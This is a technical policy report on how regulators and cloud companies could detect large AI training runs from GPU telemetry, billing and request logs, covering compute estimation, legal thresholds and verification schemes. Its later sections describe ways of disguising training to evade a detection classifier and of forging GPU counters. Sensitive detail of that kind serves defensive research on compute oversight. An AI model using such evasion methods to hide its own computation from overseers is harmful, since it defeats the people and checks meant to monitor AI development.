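Public cluster traces record how busy a service's GPUs were but not how many requests it received, while public request logs record the requests but not GPU use. Yao and colleagues released a log of 13 million requests to 142 models between July 2024 and October 2025. It records each request's time, model, input and output length, and settings, plus scrambled codes that show when prompts begin with the same text.

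Two other widely used logs come from Microsoft's cloud. One of the Azure logs covers more than 44 million requests over nine days. BurstGPT has more than 10 million requests. Vercellino and colleagues report that it covers 213 days, while Yao and colleagues report 121, and they may be describing different versions. None of these logs includes GPU utilization, memory or power.

If an ASI service had 5% utilization, the missing request log could show a classifier whether the service had few customers or its software was using the chip poorly. Request logs also show that serving is changing. In Yao and colleagues' log, the median answer was 87 tokens (word fragments) for ordinary requests and 1,782 for requests to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Longer answers keep a GPU busy for longer, so a classifier that identifies serving by its pauses may miss more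 of the services that run reasoning models.

One way to combine the two halves is to generate the missing readings. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) presents a method that treats serving as a sequence of states, such as prefill, decode and idle:

1. Measure a server's power while it handles known requests.
2. Learn how the requests move the server between states and how much power it draws in each state.
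3. Apply the result to a new stream of requests to produce an artificial power trace.

For most of the tested setups, the median error in total energy was below 5%, and the artificial traces showed the same patterns over time as the real ones. Applying the method to a public request log could produce months of realistic serving data. But it can only reproduce the kinds of servers that someone has already measured, so a classifier that performed well on its output might still fail on an unfamiliar service.

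Wang and colleagues matched each serving run's requests to its power readings in LLM-PowerTrace. The runs cover models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs. These are benchmark runs, though, and demand on a real service is less predictable. In Yao and colleagues' log, the busiest minute for one model had 88 times as many tokens as its average active minute. An operator could provide the missing production data by publishing request times, token counts and GPU readings for a single service over a few weeks, without releasing any prompts.

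## Estimating model size and training compute from job records

An analyst who has correctly identified a training job may still need two numbers. One is the model's size, meaning how many weights (also called parameters) it has. The other is its training compute, the FLOP spent on training it. Large models usually take more compute, but a small model can overtake a larger one if its developers train it on more text. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a language model with 3.8 billion weights that took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and another with 600 million weights that took about 1.3 × 10²³. The annex calculates both with a standard approximation:

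C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications in a training step (one forward, two backward), each of which needs one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. Developers trained the smaller model on 36 trillion tokens and the larger one on 3.3 trillion.

Developers know P and D, but neither is in a scheduler record, so an outsider has to start from the hardware.

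### Compute from GPUs and time

The hardware formula is

C = N × F × u × t

- N is the number of GPUs.
- F is the peak speed of one GPU, in FLOP per second.
- u is the fraction of that peak that the job achieves on average.
- t is the running time in seconds.

The scheduler record gives N and t, and the manufacturer's specifications give F if the record includes the GPU model. Setting u to 1 gives an upper limit on the compute. A more precise estimate requires a value for u, which is by far the hardest of the four to find.

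The European Commission uses the same formula but calls the fourth quantity "GPU utilisation", which the annex doesn't define. Its examples assume 50%. For a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the formula gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who took "GPU utilisation" to mean the standard monitoring figure and read 99% would get 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much.

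### Why reported GPU utilization cannot stand in for u

The standard reading measures the share of time that a kernel was running, so a job that keeps only one of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors busy can show 100%, as Sheinberg and colleagues observed. The job's u, which measures how much arithmetic the chip did, is below 1%.

SM activity is closer to u. At Acme its median was about 40%, so using the standard reading of 97% to 99% in its place would inflate an estimate about 2.5 times. Even 40% probably overstates the arithmetic, because SM activity includes time spent waiting for memory. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), real training rarely comes near the theoretical peak because of memory effects, scheduling, communication delays and the structure of the kernels. (MFU, or model FLOP utilization, is the usual name for u.)

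Wang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI*, published enough detail to estimate u for several models. They add up the time that a training step needs for arithmetic, memory access, loading data and exchanging gradients, and assume that each part of the hardware runs at 70% of its rated speed. Applying their method to three of their models, on a V100 with a peak of 15 trillion FLOP per second, gives:

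| Model | FLOP per step | Estimated time per step | Estimated u |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 1.56 trillion | 0.21 s | 50% |
| BERT (text) | 2.1 trillion | 0.40 s | 35% |
| Multi-Interests (recommendation) | 0.106 trillion | 0.25 s | 3% |

These step times are calculated using the memory speed that the study lists for PAI's general cluster. The team's own estimates were within 10% of the measured time for most models. Testing the arithmetic alone would be misleading. For example, ResNet50's arithmetic ran at about 83% of peak, but memory access and data transfers take up enough of each step to lower u to around 50%.

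The recommendation model spends most of its step reading memory, so its GPU could look busy while doing very little arithmetic. Across the PAI jobs, weighted by the number of GPUs, arithmetic took only 13% of the time. If the GPUs ran at 70% of peak speed during that time, u would be about 9%.

An operator could measure u more directly on newer chips. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that before the H100 generation, measuring compute throughput required profiling one kernel at a time, which slowed the program. On newer chips, NVIDIA's standard management library can sample performance counters while a program runs. None of the public traces links these readings to individual jobs.

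### The largest generative AI job at ASI

Li and colleagues report that the largest generative AI job on Alibaba's ASI cluster used over 2,000 "high-end" GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours. The GPU-hours already combine N and t, so the calculation needs only F and u. With an assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100:

800,000 × 3,600 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

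A job that used 800,000 GPU-hours could have performed at most about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a utilization (u) of 0.35, the estimate is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are below the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in current laws.

The result depends on several assumptions. Li and colleagues don't name the GPU, and ASI's chips differ widely in speed.

| Assumed peak per GPU | Upper limit (u = 1) | With u = 0.35 |
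|---|---|---|
| 148 trillion (NVIDIA H20, 16-bit) | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 203 trillion (XPU-A, 16-bit) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last row allows for a faster number format. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, notes that halving the precision of the numbers typically doubles the operations per second on the same chip. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a job accumulates FLOP about twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit format on the same hardware. Scheduler records don't list the format.

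"More than 800,000" GPU-hours is also a minimum, so the upper limits in the table could be somewhat too low. But even with every GPU running constantly at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a job would need about 2.8 million GPU-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and "more than 800,000" is very unlikely to describe a number that large.

The paper doesn't give the job's type, and batch inference also runs on many GPUs, so the job may not have been training. If it was, the figure covers only this job, which may not be all of the model's training. The developers may have split the run over several jobs, as happened at Acme, or started from existing weights, whose training compute the Commission would count toward the new model's total.

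Some training software, including the second version at Acme, recalculates intermediate results to save memory. The hardware formula includes this extra arithmetic, but the Commission says developers need not count it.

The Commission accepts any method that a developer judges accurate to within 30%. An outsider who knew the exact GPU-hours and the chip would still need to know u to about that accuracy, but the three values estimated from the PAI study differ by a factor of 17. Developers can check their estimates by comparing the hardware formula's result with 6PD. The Joint Research Centre found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. The Centre suggests that a large gap could alert a regulator to undercounting.

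An analyst can't determine a model's size from training compute alone. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could have trained a 7-billion-weight model on about 24 trillion tokens or a 70-billion-weight model on about 2.4 trillion. The analyst also needs other evidence, most obviously memory data.

### Memory per weight

A program must store the weights somewhere, and the number of bytes per weight depends on what the program does with them. Take a model with 7 billion weights:

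| Use | Bytes per weight | Memory for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, 4-bit | 0.5 | 3.5 GB |
| Serving, 8-bit | 1 | 7 GB |
| Serving, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Training all weights with Adam | 16 | 112 GB |

Adam, a common optimizer, uses 12 of the 16 bytes per weight. It stores a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages of its gradient, each taking four bytes.

To estimate the size of an unknown model, an analyst would divide the memory in use by the bytes per weight. A job using 112 GB could be training a model with 7 billion weights, serving one with 56 billion in 16-bit format, or serving one with 224 billion in 4-bit format. The analyst must therefore classify the job first, because mistaking training for 16-bit serving makes the estimate eight times too large.

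Even when a job is classified correctly, its memory reading includes more than the weights and the optimizer's records, because training also stores the intermediate results of the forward pass, which grow with the batch size. In the Samsung SDS run described earlier, 16 GPUs held 82 GB each, or about 1,300 GB in all. Dividing by 16 bytes per weight gives 82 billion weights, but the model had fewer than 33 billion.

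### Software that reserves memory in advance

Serving software often claims most of a GPU's memory when it starts and uses it as requests arrive, mainly for the cache that holds each conversation. The monitor then reports the reservation, whatever the size of the model. Li and colleagues tested four Qwen models on H20 GPUs, which have 96 GB each. If a service for each model reserved 94% of the memory, the share that generative AI services at ASI used, an analyst who assumed 16-bit weights would get these sizes:

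| Model | GPUs | Memory for weights | Memory reserved | Inferred size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 1 | 16 GB | 90 GB | 45 billion |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1 | 28 GB | 90 GB | 45 billion |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 8 | 64 GB | 722 GB | 361 billion |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 144 GB | 722 GB | 361 billion |

The readings show the number of GPUs but nothing about the model. An operator with per-second readings might see the weights load before the program reserves the rest of the memory, but an hourly average would hide this step.

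Training software can also reserve more memory than it is using, and an outside monitor can't distinguish reserved memory from memory in use. Hu, Ye and colleagues separated the two at Acme by recording memory from inside the training program.

### Small add-ons and split models

A LoRA fine-tuning job might train an add-on of 70 million weights for a frozen model with 7 billion. The frozen model takes 14 GB and the add-on about 1.1 GB at 16 bytes per weight, roughly 15 GB before working data. An analyst who assumed ordinary training would infer a model with under a billion weights. This error is likely with ASI, whose job types don't separate LoRA from other training. Frozen weights also require less compute because the program skips their gradients. The Joint Research Centre counts four FLOP per token for each frozen weight instead of six.

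Developers can also split a model over several GPUs, so an analyst has to add up the memory of all the GPUs in the job. The total is right only if the job holds a single copy of the model. Acme's run on 2,048 GPUs spread a full copy of the weights over each group of 64, so the total would count the weights 32 times. The same overcounting happens when a service runs many copies of a small model.

Some large models are stored almost entirely outside GPU memory. The Multi-Interests model in the PAI study has about 239 GB of weights and optimizer state, which parameter servers keep in main memory.

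### Gradient traffic and model size

GPUs that train copies of one model exchange one gradient per weight at every step, so the traffic per step should grow in proportion to the size of the model. In a common method called ring all-reduce, each of N GPUs sends

traffic per step = 2 × (N − 1) / N × P × (bytes per gradient)

When eight GPUs train a model with 7 billion weights and use ring all-reduce to combine gradients stored in two bytes each, each GPU sends 24.5 GB per synchronization. An analyst who knew the synchronization method could work backward from the traffic to the number of weights.

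The models in the PAI study show where this works. The sizes below include the optimizer's records.

| Model | Size | Network traffic per step | Traffic divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 204 MB | 357 MB | 1.75 |
| BERT | 1.3 GB | 1.5 GB | 1.2 |
| GCN (recommendation) | 54 GB | 3 GB | 0.06 |
| Multi-Interests | 239 GB | 122 MB | 0.0005 |

For ResNet50 and BERT, the traffic between GPUs gives the right order of magnitude for model size. The two recommendation models store a separate list of numbers for each product or user, and each batch of data involves only a few of these lists, so the GPUs exchange only a small part of the model. For Multi-Interests, one of these two models, a size estimate based on traffic would be about 2,000 times too small.

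The time a job spends on communication is a much worse guide to model size than the number of bytes. Wang and colleagues studied tens of thousands of PAI training jobs from December 2018 and January 2019 and estimated that exchanging weights and gradients took about 62% of execution time. That figure weights each job by its number of GPUs. The average per job was 22%, because large jobs communicate more and single-GPU jobs don't exchange gradients. They calculated these shares and did not measure them, using

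communication time = data to transfer / speed of the link

Communication time depends as much on link speed as on model size. At 70% of the rated speeds in the study, 14 GB of gradients would take 6.4 seconds over the 25-gigabit network between servers and 0.4 seconds over NVLink. For GCN, the team estimated that communication would take almost 95% of training time with parameter servers on the slower links. With a method that used NVLink, it took 25%. An analyst who inferred model size from the communication share would wrongly conclude that the two setups were training models of very different sizes.

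Estimating model size from the bytes sent per training step requires network readings frequent enough to separate the steps. Over an hour, a small model trained for many steps can generate as much traffic as a large model trained for few. When developers split a model across GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results as well as gradients, which makes the model look larger than it is.

### Model sizes from declared names

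The ASI study has the best figures on the size of models in production, and they don't come from hardware readings. In one month of online inference with Qwen models, 60.9% of GPU-hours went to models with up to 30 billion weights, 35.0% to those with 30 to 100 billion and 4.1% to larger ones. Li and colleagues explain that users prefer small models because they cost less and, after fine-tuning, perform well enough for a particular purpose. These shares probably understate the preference, since a large model needs more GPUs per copy.

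The grouping relies on model information that users supplied. This works for Qwen because Alibaba publishes its models with their sizes, usually in the name. Li and colleagues don't describe checking the names against the hardware, and the memory readings would have been little help, since a 94% reservation looks the same for an 8-billion-weight model and a 14-billion-weight one. A model that a company is still developing has no published size, and its developers can name it anything.

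## What the traces imply for a regulator's classifier

A regulator enforcing a compute threshold has to find a few large training runs among millions of jobs. Cloud companies are the obvious place to look because they already hold the job records.

### The proposal for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a cloud company should work as follows:

1. List the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
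2. Collect telemetry from known workloads on each configuration, if possible together with other companies that offer similar hardware.
3. Set technical thresholds for each category of workload, or train a classifier, and test the result on that data.
4. Verify the identity of any customer who wants one of these configurations and ask what the customer will use it for.
5. Run the classifier on the customer's workloads, compare the result with the declaration, and investigate where confidence is low.

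Customers can hardly alter the billing data used for the first sorting, but they can change a program to disturb its power or utilization readings. Doing so would probably slow the program down.

Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 NVIDIA H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, the hardware formula gives only about 38,000 GPUs at the same 34%, and about 13,000 at full speed. A company that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 GPUs could miss a run above the threshold, so the lowest figure is the safest cut-off for the first sorting.

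Heim and colleagues wanted companies to record a customer's total computation and how fast the customer could compute. A customer might train a model for 20 days at one company and finish it at another, so that neither total reached the threshold. Each company could still tell from the size of the cluster that the customer was computing at the necessary rate.

The evidence is strong for the billing step but weaker for the classifier, because the cited 95% accuracy comes from identifying the architecture of finished training runs, which is a different task from distinguishing training from inference.

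### Classification in international agreements

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for governments to check each other's training runs. At random times, software built into each chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would check that this record could have produced the saved copies.

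Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] · Tₘ / T, with q = [H / (a·T·C)] · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

- p is the desired chance of catching the run.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP, and T its length in days.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, and C the number of chips the owner has.
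- f is the number of copies each chip saves per day, and Tₘ the length of the monitoring period in days.

q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and saved a copy. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year occupies about 314 of them. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, q is about 0.3%, and 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run.

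This scheme hardly uses telemetry, but it still has a classification problem. The same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from saving weights. If the owner above exempted 5% of its chips, those 5,000 chips could do up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 16 times the compute of the training run that the inspections were meant to catch.

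*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives classification a smaller role. Developers would declare their large workloads, and inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work on trusted computers. Power meters or similar sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips did. A developer who made a false declaration would then have to get it past an attempt to reproduce the work, which is much harder than making a job look like inference on a power graph.

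Non-AI work is harder to check in this way. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to other chips, developing a checking procedure for each kind of program, or classifying it as non-AI from its code, its pattern of data movement or the design of the cluster. In their working paper, they acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or lack serious testing.

### Which laws set a threshold

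Two laws with compute thresholds applied in October 2026. The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

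California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

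Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A related Commerce Department proposal from early 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

Article 51 of the AI Act does not require cloud companies to classify their customers' workloads. In the Act's rules on general-purpose models, a "provider" is the company that develops the model. The duties listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents, also fall on developers. A classifier could still help a regulator find a developer who has not come forward, but the cloud company would probably be running it voluntarily or under a separate order not contained in the threshold rules.

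### How many alarms would be false

Rahman and Tajdari report the best published error rates for a training detector that uses ordinary telemetry, with 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate. They measured these rates on 30-second windows of laboratory runs, most of which were training. Suppose the same rates held for whole jobs on a real cluster, and the classifier examined 10,000 such jobs.

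| Share of jobs that are training | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 1,929 of 1,950 | 246 of 8,050 | 89% |
| 1% | 99 of 100 | 303 of 9,900 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 306 of 9,990 | 3% |

The first row uses training's share of the workload on Alibaba's ASI cluster, which is probably a share of GPU time rather than of jobs. The lower rows are closer to a regulator's problem, because runs near a legal threshold are a tiny part of all training.

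The rates for single windows may not hold for whole jobs. A five-minute job contains 19 overlapping windows. If the company flagged a job whenever any one window looked like training, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 45% of five-minute jobs that were not training. Requiring most windows to agree would remove nearly all of these random errors, but it would not help with a program that looks like training from start to finish. The laboratory runs covered too few programs to show how common such programs are.

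Filtering by size would reduce false alarms far more than improving the classifier would. ASI ran about 14 million jobs in six months. If four-fifths of them were not training, a 3.06% false-positive rate would produce more than 340,000 false alarms. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Zhang and Liao put ASI's total supply at 588 million GPU-hours. The cluster could therefore have run at most 210 projects of that size. Even if none of them were training, the classifier would produce about six false alarms. If 20 were, its precision would be about 77%.

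A regulator's classifier needs each project's total GPU use, and filtering by machine type is a poor substitute. Only 30.8% of ASI's machines could host a job needing eight GPUs on one machine, but they held 74.3% of the GPUs. Filtering for those machines would have left most of the cluster's GPUs to examine.

A classifier applied only above a compute threshold also misses dangerous models that take little compute. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

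### Judging a customer's whole project

Single jobs are the wrong unit for a regulator's classifier, because in the Acme records failures and restarts split pre-training runs into many jobs, and cancelled jobs used most of the GPU time.

Reinforcement learning adds another reason, because much of it is inference, with the model attempting tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, then a reinforcement-learning campaign on about 10,500 GPUs for around four weeks. During the campaign, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs ran the model for every one that trained it.

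| Stage | GPU-days | Share of GPUs updating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | about 135,000 | all |
| Reinforcement learning | about 294,000 | about 16% to 20% |

A classifier that labeled every GPU correctly would therefore have counted only about 42% to 45% of the GPU time behind this model as training. California's threshold includes reinforcement learning, and its most natural reading also covers the attempts, so a regulator who added up only the "training" jobs could undercount by more than a factor of two.

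The developers also changed the number of training GPUs during the campaign, using five layouts in all. A rule that linked jobs only if they used the same number of GPUs could have split this campaign into several runs.

Cloud companies can link related jobs more easily than readers of public traces can. On ASI, the job identifier is blank in most execution records, and users at a Chinese research cluster shared accounts, but a cloud company knows who pays for each GPU. Adding up everything a customer ran overstates the compute behind any one model, so a high total justifies a question to the customer but can't establish a violation. The total also leaves out any part of a run that the customer did at another company, unless the companies or the regulator can combine their records.

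### Checking declarations

A declared label is useful even if nobody trusts it, because a cloud company can test it against how the customer uses the GPUs. If a customer declares a live service, for example, its GPU use should rise and fall each day, as it does for ASI's services. A customer who keeps thousands of GPUs equally busy day and night for a month should have an explanation, such as users in many time zones. Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so they could look for signs of incoming requests.

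Declarations of offline inference are much harder to contradict, because such work keeps GPUs busy, has no daily peak from user activity, and needs little internet traffic. A customer trying to hide a training run would do best to declare it as a large batch job, like generating synthetic data. The company would probably have to ask for other evidence, such as a sample of the output.

Consistency between a customer's own records proves little, as with ASI's labels, because a customer can repeat a false label in every record.

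### New chips, new software and unclear results

ASI had 13 accelerator models and added about 44,000 GPUs in six months, whereas Heim and colleagues expected that a cloud company might have fairly few hardware configurations to cover, since companies tend to specialize. Measuring the false-positive rate on each accelerator model would take more than 14,000 verified non-training jobs, at around 1,100 per model.

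The company would also have to repeat the work whenever jobs changed, as Acme's evaluation jobs and ASI's services did. Heim and colleagues' process has no step for refitting the classifier. A company could add one by verifying a small random sample of jobs every few months, and immediately after any change in hardware or record-keeping.

Non-NVIDIA chips are the largest gap. They made up at least 59.4% of ASI's GPUs, and both 2026 training detectors used only NVIDIA hardware. If training were spread evenly over the cluster and the classifier worked only on NVIDIA chips, its recall would fall from 98.9% to about 40%. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a standard measurement interface among the main obstacles to monitoring different accelerators.

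A classifier should return "undetermined" for a chip or program that nobody has tested. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability of training, so a company could also set two cut-offs, for example clearing jobs below 10%, flagging those above 90%, and leaving the rest undetermined. It should first correct the probabilities for the cluster's share of training, because otherwise a score of 90% will not mean a 90% chance of training.

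A regulator must follow up on undetermined results, or customers with something to hide will try to get them. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for ambiguous findings under an international agreement: ask for clarification, investigate the specific case, demand a more intrusive check, order a temporary pause, and impose a partial penalty. These steps would also suit a national regulator. Most cases should end with the request for clarification.

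### General-purpose or narrow

Under both laws, coverage depends on a model's generality as well as its training compute. California's covers models designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains that the guidelines don't treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained only for a narrow task, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

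Public traces show what a model is for only through what people declared or wrote down. A transformer that transcribes speech and one that writes essays can run the same matrix multiplications on the same number of GPUs. They differ mostly in their training data, which hardware counters don't record. Shavit similarly argues that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

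Jobs are also hard to classify from scheduler databases. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on choosing GPU configurations for language models, examined 500,000 jobs on a university-style shared cluster whose records did not show which model each job used. Only 903 jobs appeared to use vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The researchers could have learned more from the job scripts but chose not to read them, for privacy reasons.

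A classifier can help a regulator only by showing which developers to ask. The regulator still has to ask them whether a model is general-purpose, and then test the model or examine its data if the answer seems doubtful.

### When the customer disguises the job

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against attempts to fool it. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results. The 20 families of disguise included running the GPU at low utilization, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing weight updates with inference.

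| Disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on ordinary jobs | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the pattern of utilization | 6% to 96% | 59% to 100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other programs | 0% to 91% | 80% to 100% |
| Hiding training among inference | 52% to 60% | 87% to 100% |
| Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 72% to 100% | 100% |
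| Using a stolen copy of the classifier | not tested | 43% to 87% |

A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs is therefore unreliable against anyone who tries to evade it, even if it scores almost perfectly on ordinary jobs. Retraining helps a lot. The last row is the worst case. In one version, the program ran its own copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training stayed below 30%. A company should keep its classifier secret and change it from time to time.

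Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has the advantage, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. This argument seems incomplete, because a power monitor doesn't measure how much text the GPU has processed. A server running the model on three times as much text can use the same energy as a training job.

Their argument about cost is better. Suppose a developer disguises training by running 20 batches of inference for every training step on a batch of the same size. If a training step takes as much computing as three inference batches, the disguised run takes 23/3 times as much computing as the plain one, or nearly eight times. A run that needed 2.8 million GPU-hours would then need more than 21 million, and the billing records would make the customer look even more suspicious. However, a company with millions of users already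 runs enough inference to hide training in, and pays nothing extra. Billing data and classifiers are both weakest against such companies, which are also among the most likely to train frontier models.

### Falsified readings

All of this assumes the readings are true. That is reasonable when a customer rents GPUs, because the customer normally controls only the programs on them and the cloud company reads the counters. The assumption fails when a company trains models in its own data centers. Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that researchers have broken NVIDIA's protected computing mode at low cost.

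Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results depend on trusted hardware. They ask for counters that the operator can't tamper with, a signature on each reading, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. Monfared and colleagues tested methods that need no trusted hardware. An inspector sends the GPU a puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. The delay doesn't show whether the other work is training, and the puzzles use power and computing time. The method could therefore expose a GPU that an operator reports as idle, but it couldn't replace a classifier.

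An inspector's own power probe would also avoid relying on the chip's counters, but someone has to install it, protect it from tampering and show that it works on more than the single chip researchers have tested.

### Privacy

The strongest argument for telemetry is that it reveals less than the alternatives. Utilization, power and temperature readings contain no weights, training data or prompts, and cloud companies already collect many of these readings. Inspecting customers' code would answer most of the questions above, but companies normally promise not to.

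In the MIT challenge, one minute of telemetry was usually enough to identify a network's design. A developer may regard its design as a trade secret, and if a regulator kept detailed telemetry, a leak or court request could reveal the design. Heim and colleagues also warned that some technical metadata might expose details of a customer's data.

The cloud company could run the classifier itself and send the regulator only the verdict and the estimated compute for customers above the size limit. That protects smaller customers' privacy, but the regulator has to trust the company's work. The regulator could check that work by choosing some cleared projects at random and asking their developers for code or training logs under strict confidentiality. If inspectors examined 100 such projects and found no hidden training, they could be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the cleared projects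 contained any. These checks would also give the first measurement of how much training such a classifier misses on real customers' jobs.
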